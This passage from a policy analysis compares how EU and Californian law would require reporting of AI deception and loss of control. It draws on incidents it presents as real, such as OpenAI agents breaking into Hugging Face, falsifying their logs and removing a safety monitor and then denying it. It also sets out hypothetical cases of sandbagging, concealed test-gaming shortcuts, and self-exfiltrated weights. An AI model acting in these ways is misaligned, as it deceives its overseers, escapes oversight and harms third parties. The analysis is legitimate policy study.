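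The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. Suppose the developer of the invented agent had argued that loss of control was unlikely because its agents could not work without a log. The missing log undermines that argument whether the agent lied, misunderstood its instructions or exploited a software fault. The company still needs to investigate the cause to choose a remedy, but it does not have to classify the event as deception before reconsidering the risk.

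Updates can be slow because the Code allows companies a "reasonable amount of time" to complete one, then five business days to give it to the AI Office. A company that needed six weeks to repeat its tests could take about seven weeks to tell the Office what had happened. For their most capable models, companies must also send an update at least every six months, with several exceptions.

### Which events start a deadline

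The Code has separate deadlines for incidents. It covers the four kinds of harm in the Act and adds serious cybersecurity breaches. Its deadlines for the four harms are the same as those Sidhu and colleagues say the Act sets for high-risk systems.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
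| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Under the Code, the duty also applies when the company has not confirmed a causal link but thinks one is reasonably likely. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

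The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches expressly includes "access or transfer" of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. If a model copied out its own weights, the company would have five days to report it, even if nobody was hurt.

A near miss does not start any of the four deadlines. Under the Code, it may be a reason for the company to update the Model Report or review its whole safety framework. If a serious incident happens later, the company must also report any patterns it can reasonably connect to the incident. These may include data on earlier near misses, but by then the data comes too late to serve as an early warning.

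LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify that a near miss is reportable if it indicates a material increase in the model's systemic risk. That test closely resembles California's risk condition, and a company applying it would face many of the same problems, including deciding what baseline to measure the increase from.

The next table compares the duties in four cases, assuming both laws cover the model. The last column concerns the continuing duty to manage risk, which may lead to an update of the Model Report.

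| What happens | Californian incident report | EU incident report under the Code | EU risk management under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tidying test files hides a gap in its log | Only if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | The company must consider what the event implies about the model |
| A model copies out its own weights and nobody is hurt | Only if the deception clause applies | Yes, within 5 days | As above |
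| Agents openly break into another company's systems and do little damage | No | Probably, if the breach is serious | As above |
| A model recognises a hacking test and deliberately scores badly | Only if it meets all five elements of the deception clause | No | As above, and the company must also question its test results |

In the EU, a company must respond to deception as evidence about its model, even if no harm follows. But deception triggers an incident-reporting deadline only if it is part of a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, deception can itself be a reportable incident if it reveals enough catastrophic risk.

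### Whether OpenAI had to tell the AI Office about Hugging Face

OpenAI told the European Commission about its models' breach of Hugging Face before telling the public. CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* quoted a Commission official on 31 July as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally". Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* described these briefings as voluntary, but the official's quoted remarks did not include that word.

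OpenAI probably had nothing to report under a literal reading of the Act. LawAI considers serious harm to property the only one of the four listed harms that could plausibly apply. In rules written for AI systems, "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Its guidelines, like the Code, treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could be read to cover only attacks on the model. LawAI argues that attacks by the model count too, because a model that copies its own weights out is the attacker. The Code also requires a report if a model's "involvement" leads to a serious breach, which fits the Hugging Face incident well.

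The breach must still be "serious", which neither the guidelines nor the Code defines precisely. To show that it was, LawAI points out that the agents escaped their isolation, how many took part and that some falsified their own records. In this argument, deception is only one sign of how serious the cyberattack was. A regulator would not have to connect the false records to a particular safeguard, although it would under the Californian clause.

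A separate dispute is whether the Act covered the models at all. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argued in August that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and he understood the model to be unreleased and the test internal. He called this exclusion a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

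His argument is strong for the internal research model that most of the agents used, but the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released that model on 9 July, after the test had begun but two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. LawAI considers Sol's involvement enough for the Act to apply, since the Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly. LawAI adds that any useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. It would have been much harder to apply the Act to an attack by the internal model alone.

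The Commission may take a still broader view. A Commission official said the Act could apply if a model escaped a test and affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays reporting by Euronews. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might support this view. But an accidental escape is hard to describe as such a test, because OpenAI had not chosen to test its models on a real company.

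The notice was probably required under the Code, which OpenAI had signed. It is less certain that the Act itself required it, because neither the Code nor the guidelines bind a court. In LawAI's analysis, Herbosch (2026) concluded that the breach was reportable but that similar incidents in future might not be. OpenAI's notice does not prove that the European duty works, because a company that read the law more narrowly could have stayed silent and had a respectable defence.

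### What OpenAI reported afterwards

OpenAI's later reporting was uneven. In May 2026, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the Office about its agent's breach of the Australian health portal.

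Yet Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* reported on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the dormant German wiki its agents had used as a message board. Nobody had shown that the episode caused measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that neither OpenAI nor the Commission had explained which obligation the report was meant to satisfy, and that the Code sets no obvious deadline for reporting misbehaviour without a concrete consequence. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the story became public.

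OpenAI thus reported an episode that hardly fits the European definition but did not report one that involved attempted theft. The company may have had good reasons that it has not made public, such as the wiki being a German-language site that had been in the news for days. But one would also expect this pattern if the definition gave companies little guidance and public attention influenced what they reported.

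### What the AI Office can enforce

Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's public statement about Hugging Face. It can now demand documents and other information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can test a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

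The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quoted an industry executive who expected the Office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

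The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and the monitoring of models after release, and Mondaq reports that the recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. In October, the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents. As of October, the Commission had not announced any breach of the Act or any penalty.

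The Office also has sources other than the developer. People with a professional connection to a developer, including contractors, can send it reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. That would suit an outside tester who found an unreported deception, although anonymity would not give the tester legal protection if the developer identified them. Firms that build products on a model can also complain about its developer. The public complaints tool does not cover these duties.

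The AI Office needs staff to use these powers. It had more than 140, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, when the Commission answered a parliamentary question reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The unit has to investigate incidents and read long technical reports from several companies.

### California's own channel for risk

California also collects information about risk when no incident has occurred, from the frameworks that large developers publish and their regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's logic as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while public bodies verify their claims.

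A missing log that the deception clause did not cover might still appear in one of these summaries, but this reporting channel is much weaker than its European counterpart. LawAI points out that the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by looking less closely. The Californian law also authorises officials to share incident reports but not the summaries. Arnold and Llerena object to restrictions of this kind because information about deceptive behaviour that falls short of a reportable incident is of little use if it stays inside one state agency.

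A legislature can combine the two approaches, as California's has done. Developers can record patterns and near misses in regular risk reports, and the law can name events that they must report promptly rather than in the next summary. The EU could likewise add deception to the Code's list of reportable incidents while keeping it on the list of risk sources.

### How the two approaches compare

The European approach informs a regulator sooner about a model the company intends to release, because the company must submit the first Model Report by the time of release, and the report must address deception whether or not it has happened. California can be faster once a deception occurs, because its 15-day limit is shorter than the time a company might reasonably take to update a Model Report. However, that limit applies only if the company accepts that the risk condition is met. California probably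 has the advantage for a model that never leaves the company, because its law clearly covers internal use, while it is disputed whether EU law does.

An engineer can tell from California's clause that a model's false statement about a log might be reportable. The relevant European wording is harder to apply because it is spread across a list of capabilities, a list of tendencies and a description of loss of control. The EU is clearer about some related events, such as a model copying out its own weights. The Code names that event and sets a deadline for reporting it, so a company does not have to decide whether the model was being deceptive.

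Both approaches leave a company considerable discretion, and both depend on the word "materially". A Californian developer decides whether a deception demonstrates materially increased risk, while a European one decides whether an event has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The European company has less room to change its position afterwards, because it has already given the regulator those reasons and the conditions under which they would fail. It could list "an agent conceals that it disabled monitoring" as one of those conditions, which would create its own deception trigger. But it also sets its own limits for acceptable risk, and if its reasons are vague, it is hard to show that an event has undermined them.

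The EU's rules cost much more to follow. A company has to run tests, document its decisions, give independent evaluators access to its models and keep records of incidents for at least five years, although smaller companies can provide less detail. Companies bear most of these costs whether or not a model deceives anyone, so considering one more deception adds fairly little. Other laws add reporting duties when an incident occurs. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that companies covered by the EU's cybersecurity directive must send a warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Filing an incident report in California is cheap by comparison, although it may be expensive to decide whether one is required.

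European incident reports should be easier to compare than California's. The Commission published a standard template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under the Code, each company must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. California requires only a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, so officials could struggle to compare two companies' reports of the same behaviour.

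But the template helps only with events that companies report, and most deceptions would appear in Model Reports, where each company uses its own tests and risk limits. The AI Office might find the same behaviour described under different headings in several long documents, or a company might leave it out because it thought its justification still held. Under a Californian trigger without the risk condition, the state would receive short reports of the same kind of event.

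## The case for and against naming deception in law

A legislature can treat deception as a risk for companies to manage, as the EU does, or as an event they must report, as three US states do. The case for making it a reportable event rests on five premises:

1. Developers know when a model deceives them, and governments do not.
2. A model's deception of its developer is an early sign of larger harm.
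3. Deception undermines the safety tests on which a developer's other disclosures rest.
4. A trigger based on harm would leave it unreported.
5. Lawmakers can define it well enough for companies to apply.

None of these depends on a demonstrated increase in catastrophic risk, so together they support a wider trigger than the one the states enacted.

### What companies know and governments do not

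Arnold and Llerena justify mandatory reporting by pointing to the "major knowledge gap" between AI companies and governments. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) likewise describes SB 53 as transparency measures that generate evidence. This knowledge gap is especially wide for deception, because the developer is usually the only one who sees it.

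Companies can reply that they already publish such cases. OpenAI has described dozens of incidents and let outsiders read its transcripts, and Anthropic has searched its own records and reported what it found. Publication also lets far more people study the facts than a confidential report does. Arnold and Llerena themselves credit outside experts with much of the early analysis of the Hugging Face breach. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Under the statutory text on Counsel Stack, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another part of government.

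But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to disclose and when. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had made public only about a third of the incidents it described to investigators. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which gives companies a reason to say less. California's Office of Emergency Services says the government needs mandatory reports because "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

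That answers the objection, but it supports mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents in general. The same office considered the Hugging Face breach too minor to report, so someone can accept the premise and still want a narrow reporting trigger. The case for including deception in particular must rest on the other premises.

### Deception as an early warning

People can usually stop an agent once they notice what it is doing, so a model would probably have to avoid notice for a while to cause lasting damage. Lying about a safeguard is one way to do that. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, told Mission Local that security planners work out their response before an attack comes. He was criticising Newsom's veto of SB 1047, but the reasoning applies equally to a warning sign that precedes any harm.

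Critics can point out that most known cases involve models cheating on tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying they went to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Nobody has yet shown that models caught deceiving their developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.

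Deception may also be too common to be much of a warning. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model in its study of hacking tests tried to cheat some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous. If all 10 and 900 of the 990 safe models lie to their developers at least once a year, a report of a lie raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 1% to 1.1%. If the law instead counts only lies that hide a disabled safeguard, and 5 of the dangerous models and 50 of the safe ones tell such a lie, a report raises the chance to about 9%.

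The early-warning argument therefore applies much better to lies about safeguards, which the state laws cover, than to deception in general. A narrow motive is also less reassuring than it seems, because the agents in the Hugging Face breach harmed another company when they were only trying to get a good score.

The lack of proof results partly from the lack of reports. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait leave people exposed. It calls for government to receive enough information about serious incidents. A short report takes fairly little work and is a way to find out whether deception precedes anything worse. If it doesn't, the legislature can remove deception as a reporting trigger.

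This reply works only if there is also a plausible reason to expect that deception matters, because a need for evidence could justify reporting almost anything. It also assumes that somebody will revisit what triggers a report. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review the law requires does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

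### Tests that a model has misled

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can break into a well-protected server, and the model fails. The developer publishes the result, tells the state that the risk from internal use is low, and relaxes some of its controls. It later discovers that the model failed on purpose. Everything the developer has said based on that test is now unreliable, including statements it made in good faith.

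A developer could correct the record in its next risk assessment instead of filing an incident report, but that would take longer. If the company sent its quarterly summary on 1 April and discovered the deception on 10 April, its next summary would be due on 1 July, 82 days later, while an incident report would be due on 25 April. The company also decides what its assessments cover, and only large developers have to send the state these summaries, while every frontier developer must report incidents, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. For a smaller developer, the deception clause may be the only way the state would find out.

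A stronger version of the objection is that a legislature could instead require companies to correct any safety disclosure promptly once they learn that it is materially wrong. This duty would apply whether a model deliberately failed a test or the test failed because of a software fault, and nobody would have to decide which had happened. The premise is true, but it supports a duty to correct at least as well as it supports a named deception trigger. However, a deception trigger would also cover lies that no earlier disclosure depended on, such as an agent's false claim that its log was running.

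### What a harm trigger would miss

California's three harm-based categories would not cover a deception that harmed nobody. Critics can dispute whether this gap is a reason to prefer a deception trigger over other triggers that do not require harm.

Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the Californian recommendations of November 2026 would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. A near-miss trigger could cover many of the same incidents. If California adopted either, the deception clause might add little.

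A separate trigger for deception would probably still add something. An agent that hides a gap in its log may stay within its permissions, and an engineer could have stopped it at any moment, so few people would call that a loss of control. A near-miss trigger would require the company to work out what might have happened while the log was off, which it can't do without the missing entries. A deception trigger is most useful in these cases, where the company still appears to be in control but has lost some of its evidence that it is.

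### Whether companies could apply the definition

Arnold and Llerena consider deception and loss of control hard to define and prove. Chamber of Progress, the technology trade association, objected to SB 53 on similar grounds in 2025. If two companies read the clause differently, the state will receive reports it cannot compare, and the company with the stricter reading will look worse.

A company can recognise a false statement that conceals a model's own breach of a rule, even if it has not settled what the model intended. It also needs much less certainty to file a report than a court would need to impose a penalty. Some doubtful cases would remain, as they do under most reporting laws.

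Official guidance would help considerably. The bill on the House of Representatives site would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue guidelines, and would require any regulations to minimise "unnecessary ambiguity". Companies in California have so far had to interpret the law largely by themselves. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, lists "discover", which triggers the reporting deadline, among the undefined terms they should define. Companies could apply a definition of deception if an agency gave worked examples. Without examples, each company will tend to choose the reading that suits it.

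### Whether a duty would discourage looking

Even if all five premises are true, a reporting duty could do harm. A company that must report the deceptions it discovers has a reason to look less hard for them, much as Arnold and Llerena warn that companies may skimp on risk assessments. A duty may also affect what people write down, since lawyers might advise engineers to call a lie an "inaccurate status message" or to discuss it by phone.

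Larger penalties do not necessarily solve this. Suppose, using invented figures, that finding a deception is worth $1 million to a company because it can fix the fault. Reporting it would cost the company $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers, or $0.5 million if the law protects reports. A concealed deception has a 10% chance of being exposed, in which case the company pays the penalty. The table shows the company's expected gain or loss from each choice, in millions of dollars.

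| Penalty and protection | Does not look | Looks and reports | Looks and conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, reports unprotected | 0 | −2 | +0.9 |
| $50 million, reports unprotected | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $1 million, reports protected | 0 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| $50 million, reports protected | 0 | +0.5 | −4 |

With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the company does best by concealing any deception it finds. A $50 million penalty, which Moran's bill would allow after 25 days without a report, makes concealment too expensive, but the company then does best by not looking for deception. If the law protects reports without raising the penalty, concealing is still slightly better for the company than reporting. Looking and reporting is the company's best choice only when the penalty is high and the law protects reports.

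Real companies have other motives. They want their products to work, their staff may insist on monitoring, and a company that ignores deception may face a much larger disaster later. But the calculation shows why a penalty for failing to report should come with either protection or a separate duty to monitor, since otherwise the penalty falls only on companies that looked for deception.

Experience with AI so far provides little evidence on whether a reporting duty discourages developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts while SB 53 was in force, so the law evidently did not stop it from looking. But it searched after the Hugging Face breach had drawn public attention to the problem, and officials were interpreting the duty so narrowly that the company had little to fear from it.

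### What protection did for reporting in aviation and hospitals

Aviation offers better evidence. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment. The Danish parliament then made reporting mandatory but confidential, and protected controllers from penalties for what they reported, except in cases such as accidents and sabotage. The Global Aviation Information Network, a safety group of industry and government bodies, described the results in 2004. In the first year, reports rose from 15 to 980. Reports of aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50.

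Danish airspace is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous, so controllers had probably been leaving many of these events unreported. But the figures compare one organisation before and after the change, with no similar organisation for comparison, so publicity and new procedures may explain part of the rise. Denmark also introduced the duty and the protection together, so the figures cannot separate their effects. They do suggest that a duty to report need not suppress reporting if people can comply without being punished.

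Hospital staff left harm unreported mainly because they did not think it was reportable, rather than out of fear. A 2012 study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services covered patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Physicians reviewed the records of a sample of these patients to identify those harmed by their care, and the inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their incident systems had recorded each event. The systems had captured about 14% of the events. For 61% of all events, administrators said that staff had not thought the event was reportable. The remaining 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but in this instance had not.

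Legal protection would do little for staff who do not realise they have something to report. The inspector general recommended a list of potentially reportable events, which gives some support to naming deception explicitly. An engineer is more likely to report a false summary if the company's instructions mention false summaries than if they mention only "serious incidents".

Neither example matches AI closely. A Danish controller was usually reporting a personal mistake, and the hospital study concerned reports to an employer after a patient was harmed. An engineer who catches a model lying has generally done nothing wrong and has little to hide, but the company may lose customers or face a lawsuit. Protecting the company therefore matters more for AI than the Danish figures alone would suggest, and protecting employees matters mainly when the company wants them to keep quiet.

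### What the protections in Moran's bill would cost

Moran's bill would keep reports out of court and, with a few exceptions, stop governments from using them to regulate or penalise the company that filed them. The company would still be liable for anything proved from independent evidence.

The bar on evidence also covers material that a company creates for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting a report. It does not cover most of what an engineer writes while investigating, such as comments on an alert or messages to colleagues, because those notes also help to fix the fault. The bill would therefore reduce the fear of filing a report much more than the fear of writing notes during an investigation.

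Protecting reports weakens accountability less when others have their own evidence. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, so it could have sued OpenAI without seeing any report. Outsiders have no such records when a model deceives only its developer. Protection may still remove little liability in those cases, because a deception that harms nobody usually gives nobody much to sue over.

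The serious loss comes if the same model later causes harm. Suppose a developer reports in March that its agent lied about a disabled monitor, leaves the agent running, and in June the agent breaks into a hospital's systems. The report would be the best proof that the company knew about the problem in March, but under Moran's bill the hospital could neither obtain it nor use it in court. The hospital would have to prove the company's knowledge from ordinary internal records, if it could find them.

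The bill is also unclear about what counts as independent. If an official reads a report and then subpoenas the logs it describes, the company could argue that the logs came from the report, and the official could reply that the logs existed before the report. If courts accepted the company's argument, companies would have a reason to put as many facts as possible into their reports to keep those facts out of later cases.

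A narrower protection would preserve more accountability. The law could bar courts from using a report as proof that the deception happened, but let them consider it as proof of what the company knew and when. This would probably make some companies more cautious about reporting, but that seems acceptable because a company that acts promptly on what it has reported would have little reason to fear the report's date being used against it.

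### Too many reports for a small agency

If every minor lie were reportable, officials could miss the useful reports among the rest. How serious this would be depends on the number of reports. If five developers each reported 200 minor lies a year and an official needed half an hour for each, reviewing them would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. At 10,000 reports per developer, it would take about a dozen full-time officials.

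Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine minor incidents into periodic reports, and requiring disclosures that take more work only under narrow triggers. This would remove most of the burden and still show officials whether deception was becoming more common. Moran's bill is more burdensome because the Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders about every supplementary report within 30 days. A company that conscientiously sent updates could therefore create a lot of paperwork.

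California currently has the opposite problem. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said in August that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. No report under the deception clause is publicly known, so the risk of a flood of reports is a reason to widen the trigger carefully, but hardly a reason to leave it unchanged.

Businesses worry about the number of laws as well as the number of reports. Fortune (2025) reported that Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that start-ups could not afford to follow. He was objecting to SB 53 as a whole. The states' deception clauses differ little so far, since all three use the same definition, although their deadlines vary.

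### Whether state agencies could act on a report

Arnold and Llerena doubt that information does much good "inside a state agency with limited authority". They expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security, because states often lack the expertise and political standing. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, also told Mission Local that the federal government was the better regulator. But no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026), so for now an incident that isn't reported to a state usually isn't reported at all.

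States can hire experts but must compete for them. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

An agency's lack of power is harder to fix without new laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An agency that receives a report of a disabled monitor cannot order the company to restore the monitor.

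The November recommendations would change much of this. They include state-licensed auditors and, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But auditors have conflicts of interest too. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, CalMatters reported. The panel suggested that officials, rather than the companies, might assign the auditors.

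Reports are less useful when the agency receiving them is weak, but that is a better argument for strengthening the agency than for abandoning reports. Even a report that nobody acts on creates a dated record that later investigators can use, unless the law bars them from doing so.

### Dangerous acts done openly

Most people found the Hugging Face breach alarming for reasons other than deception. Drawing on Politico, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told members that OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of more than two a minute. At that speed, even an agent that recorded every action honestly could do a great deal of damage before anybody read the record.

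Defenders of the deception clause can answer that naming one behaviour does not prevent a legislature from naming others. Arnold and Llerena take this view. They want deception and loss of control to be sufficient but not necessary for a report, and would add events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures.

California and New York dropped or narrowed other triggers as they settled on the deception clause. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 had become weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The clause may have made these changes easier to accept, because the law still appeared to cover models that escape human control, but the clause didn't cause them.

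The law could reasonably treat open misconduct more leniently than hidden misconduct. If an agent records that it has exceeded its permissions, the developer can respond and correct the agent's training. A reporting duty that applied equally to open and hidden breaches would ignore that difference. But the difference matters much less once an agent attacks somebody else's computers, because the victim gains nothing from the agent's honesty towards its developer.

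### How positions shifted after July 2026

Wiener's office had promoted the deception clause in 2025 as a world first. After the Hugging Face breach, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it, because that bill had several grounds for reporting an incident. He is probably right that the breach fitted the bill's categories of autonomous behaviour and failed controls, but a report would still have depended on OpenAI accepting that the breach demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. In September, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the Illinois law, said in a statement quoted by KTVU that the agents' behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They asked AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify.

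Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, also regrets the loss of SB 1047, but for a different reason. He told Mission Local that the bill would have led towards mandatory audits and duties to prevent loss of control. In his view, OpenAI had warning signs and "continued business as usual". A reporting duty alone might not have changed that, because California could not have ordered the company to stop.

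Newsom's position has changed the most. He vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53, which he said "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, he cited agents working together "to defeat security protocols" that AI companies had set up, and asked experts how to bring incidents like the Hugging Face attack within the definition of a critical safety incident. The experts' plan would extend reporting to loss of control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

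OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In August 2026 it called SB 53 an "important foundation" and asked California to strengthen it, Engadget reported. But the monitoring duty it proposed covers only conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. An agent that lied to OpenAI about OpenAI's own monitor would not be covered. The company separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls, but a duty to prevent such behaviour would not require developers to report it to the state.

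Wiener, Newsom and OpenAI have all shifted their focus from deception to break-ins and loss of control. Wiblin notes that a law California passes next year would not normally take effect until January 2028, but could start sooner if two-thirds of each house approved it as an urgent measure or the governor called a special session.

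## Other ways to draft the trigger, tested on the same cases

A legislature unhappy with the deception clause could delete a few words from it, add other triggers beside it or replace it. Six formulations show the range:

- The enacted state clause, with all five of its elements, including the risk condition.
- The same clause without the risk condition, as in California's draft of July 2025.
- The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. It keeps the enacted clause and adds any loss of control, with or without harm.
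- Moran's bill, also in the House of Representatives. It lists behaviours such as attempts to deceive operators or circumvent safeguards, and adds near misses.
- OpenAI's proposal of August 2026. Developers would watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.
- The proposal by Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI. Reporting would turn on what is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, and an agency would refine the details by rulemaking.

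### What OpenAI asked for

In a request published on 21 August, OpenAI asked for California's SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

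The duty to monitor would fill a gap in the present law, which does not require companies to look for incidents. Extending the law to training and evaluation would add less, because the law already covers most of both if the evaluation exception is read narrowly.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident is narrow because the conduct has to threaten both a third party's security and its confidential information. An agent that wiped another company's files without reading them might fall outside it, and so might one that took over a public website with nothing secret on it, as OpenAI's agents did with the German wiki. The definition is broader in one respect, since it covers conduct that "could" get past security, even if the agent doesn't succeed.

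According to The Next Web, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider read it more cynically, as OpenAI telling the world how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the definition very closely fits the incident the company had just been through, and would cover a second Hugging Face breach but little else.

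### A standard based on what outsiders would learn

Arnold and Llerena say a report should bring out three kinds of information: anything unexpected, signs of advanced capabilities in dangerous fields such as biology and cyberattacks, and failures of safety or security. They expect the list to change, because there is less reason to report a kind of event once people thoroughly understand it and have accounted for it.

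This standard is attractive because it directly requires developers to report what the government does not know. But developers would have to predict what would surprise other people, and engineers who see agents cheat every week may not find cheating surprising. This problem is close to the circularity that Arnold and Llerena find in the risk condition. Detailed rules would remove most of it, but if a legislature enacted the standard and left the rules for later, the law would be vague in the meantime.

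### The six cases

Two of the cases are real: the Hugging Face breach, on the evidence available by late August, and the OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and later denied it. For the second, we assume the agent had the facts when it answered and meant to hide the removal. The other four are invented.

- Concealed shortcut: an agent cannot fix a bug, so it makes the program give the right answer only for the example an engineer will check, and reports the bug as fixed.
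- Provoked deception: researchers build a test in which an agent can hide a failed task from a fictional supervisor, and it does.
- Suspicious reasoning: an agent writes in its visible reasoning that it could switch off its log to hide a mistake, then leaves the log on and reports the mistake.
- Open breach: an agent doing internal work gives itself access to a server it has no permission to use, and records the change.

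The table is the author's analysis, not official rulings. "Unclear" means the arguments are close or the answer depends on a term nobody has defined. OpenAI proposed a duty to monitor, so its column assumes developers would also have to report what they found. That column tests the proposal alone, although OpenAI meant it as an addition to SB 53.

| Case | Enacted clause | Without risk condition | FRONTIER Act | Moran's bill | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena |
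|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Unclear | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Monitor removed, then denied | Unclear | Reportable | Unclear | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Concealed shortcut | Not reportable | Unclear | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Provoked deception | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Unclear | Not reportable | Unclear |
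| Suspicious reasoning | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Unclear | Not reportable | Unclear |
| Open breach | Not reportable | Not reportable | Unclear | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |

California's Office of Emergency Services has publicly taken a position on only one of these entries. It considered the Hugging Face breach not reportable under the enacted clause.

### Serious cases that the narrower drafts miss

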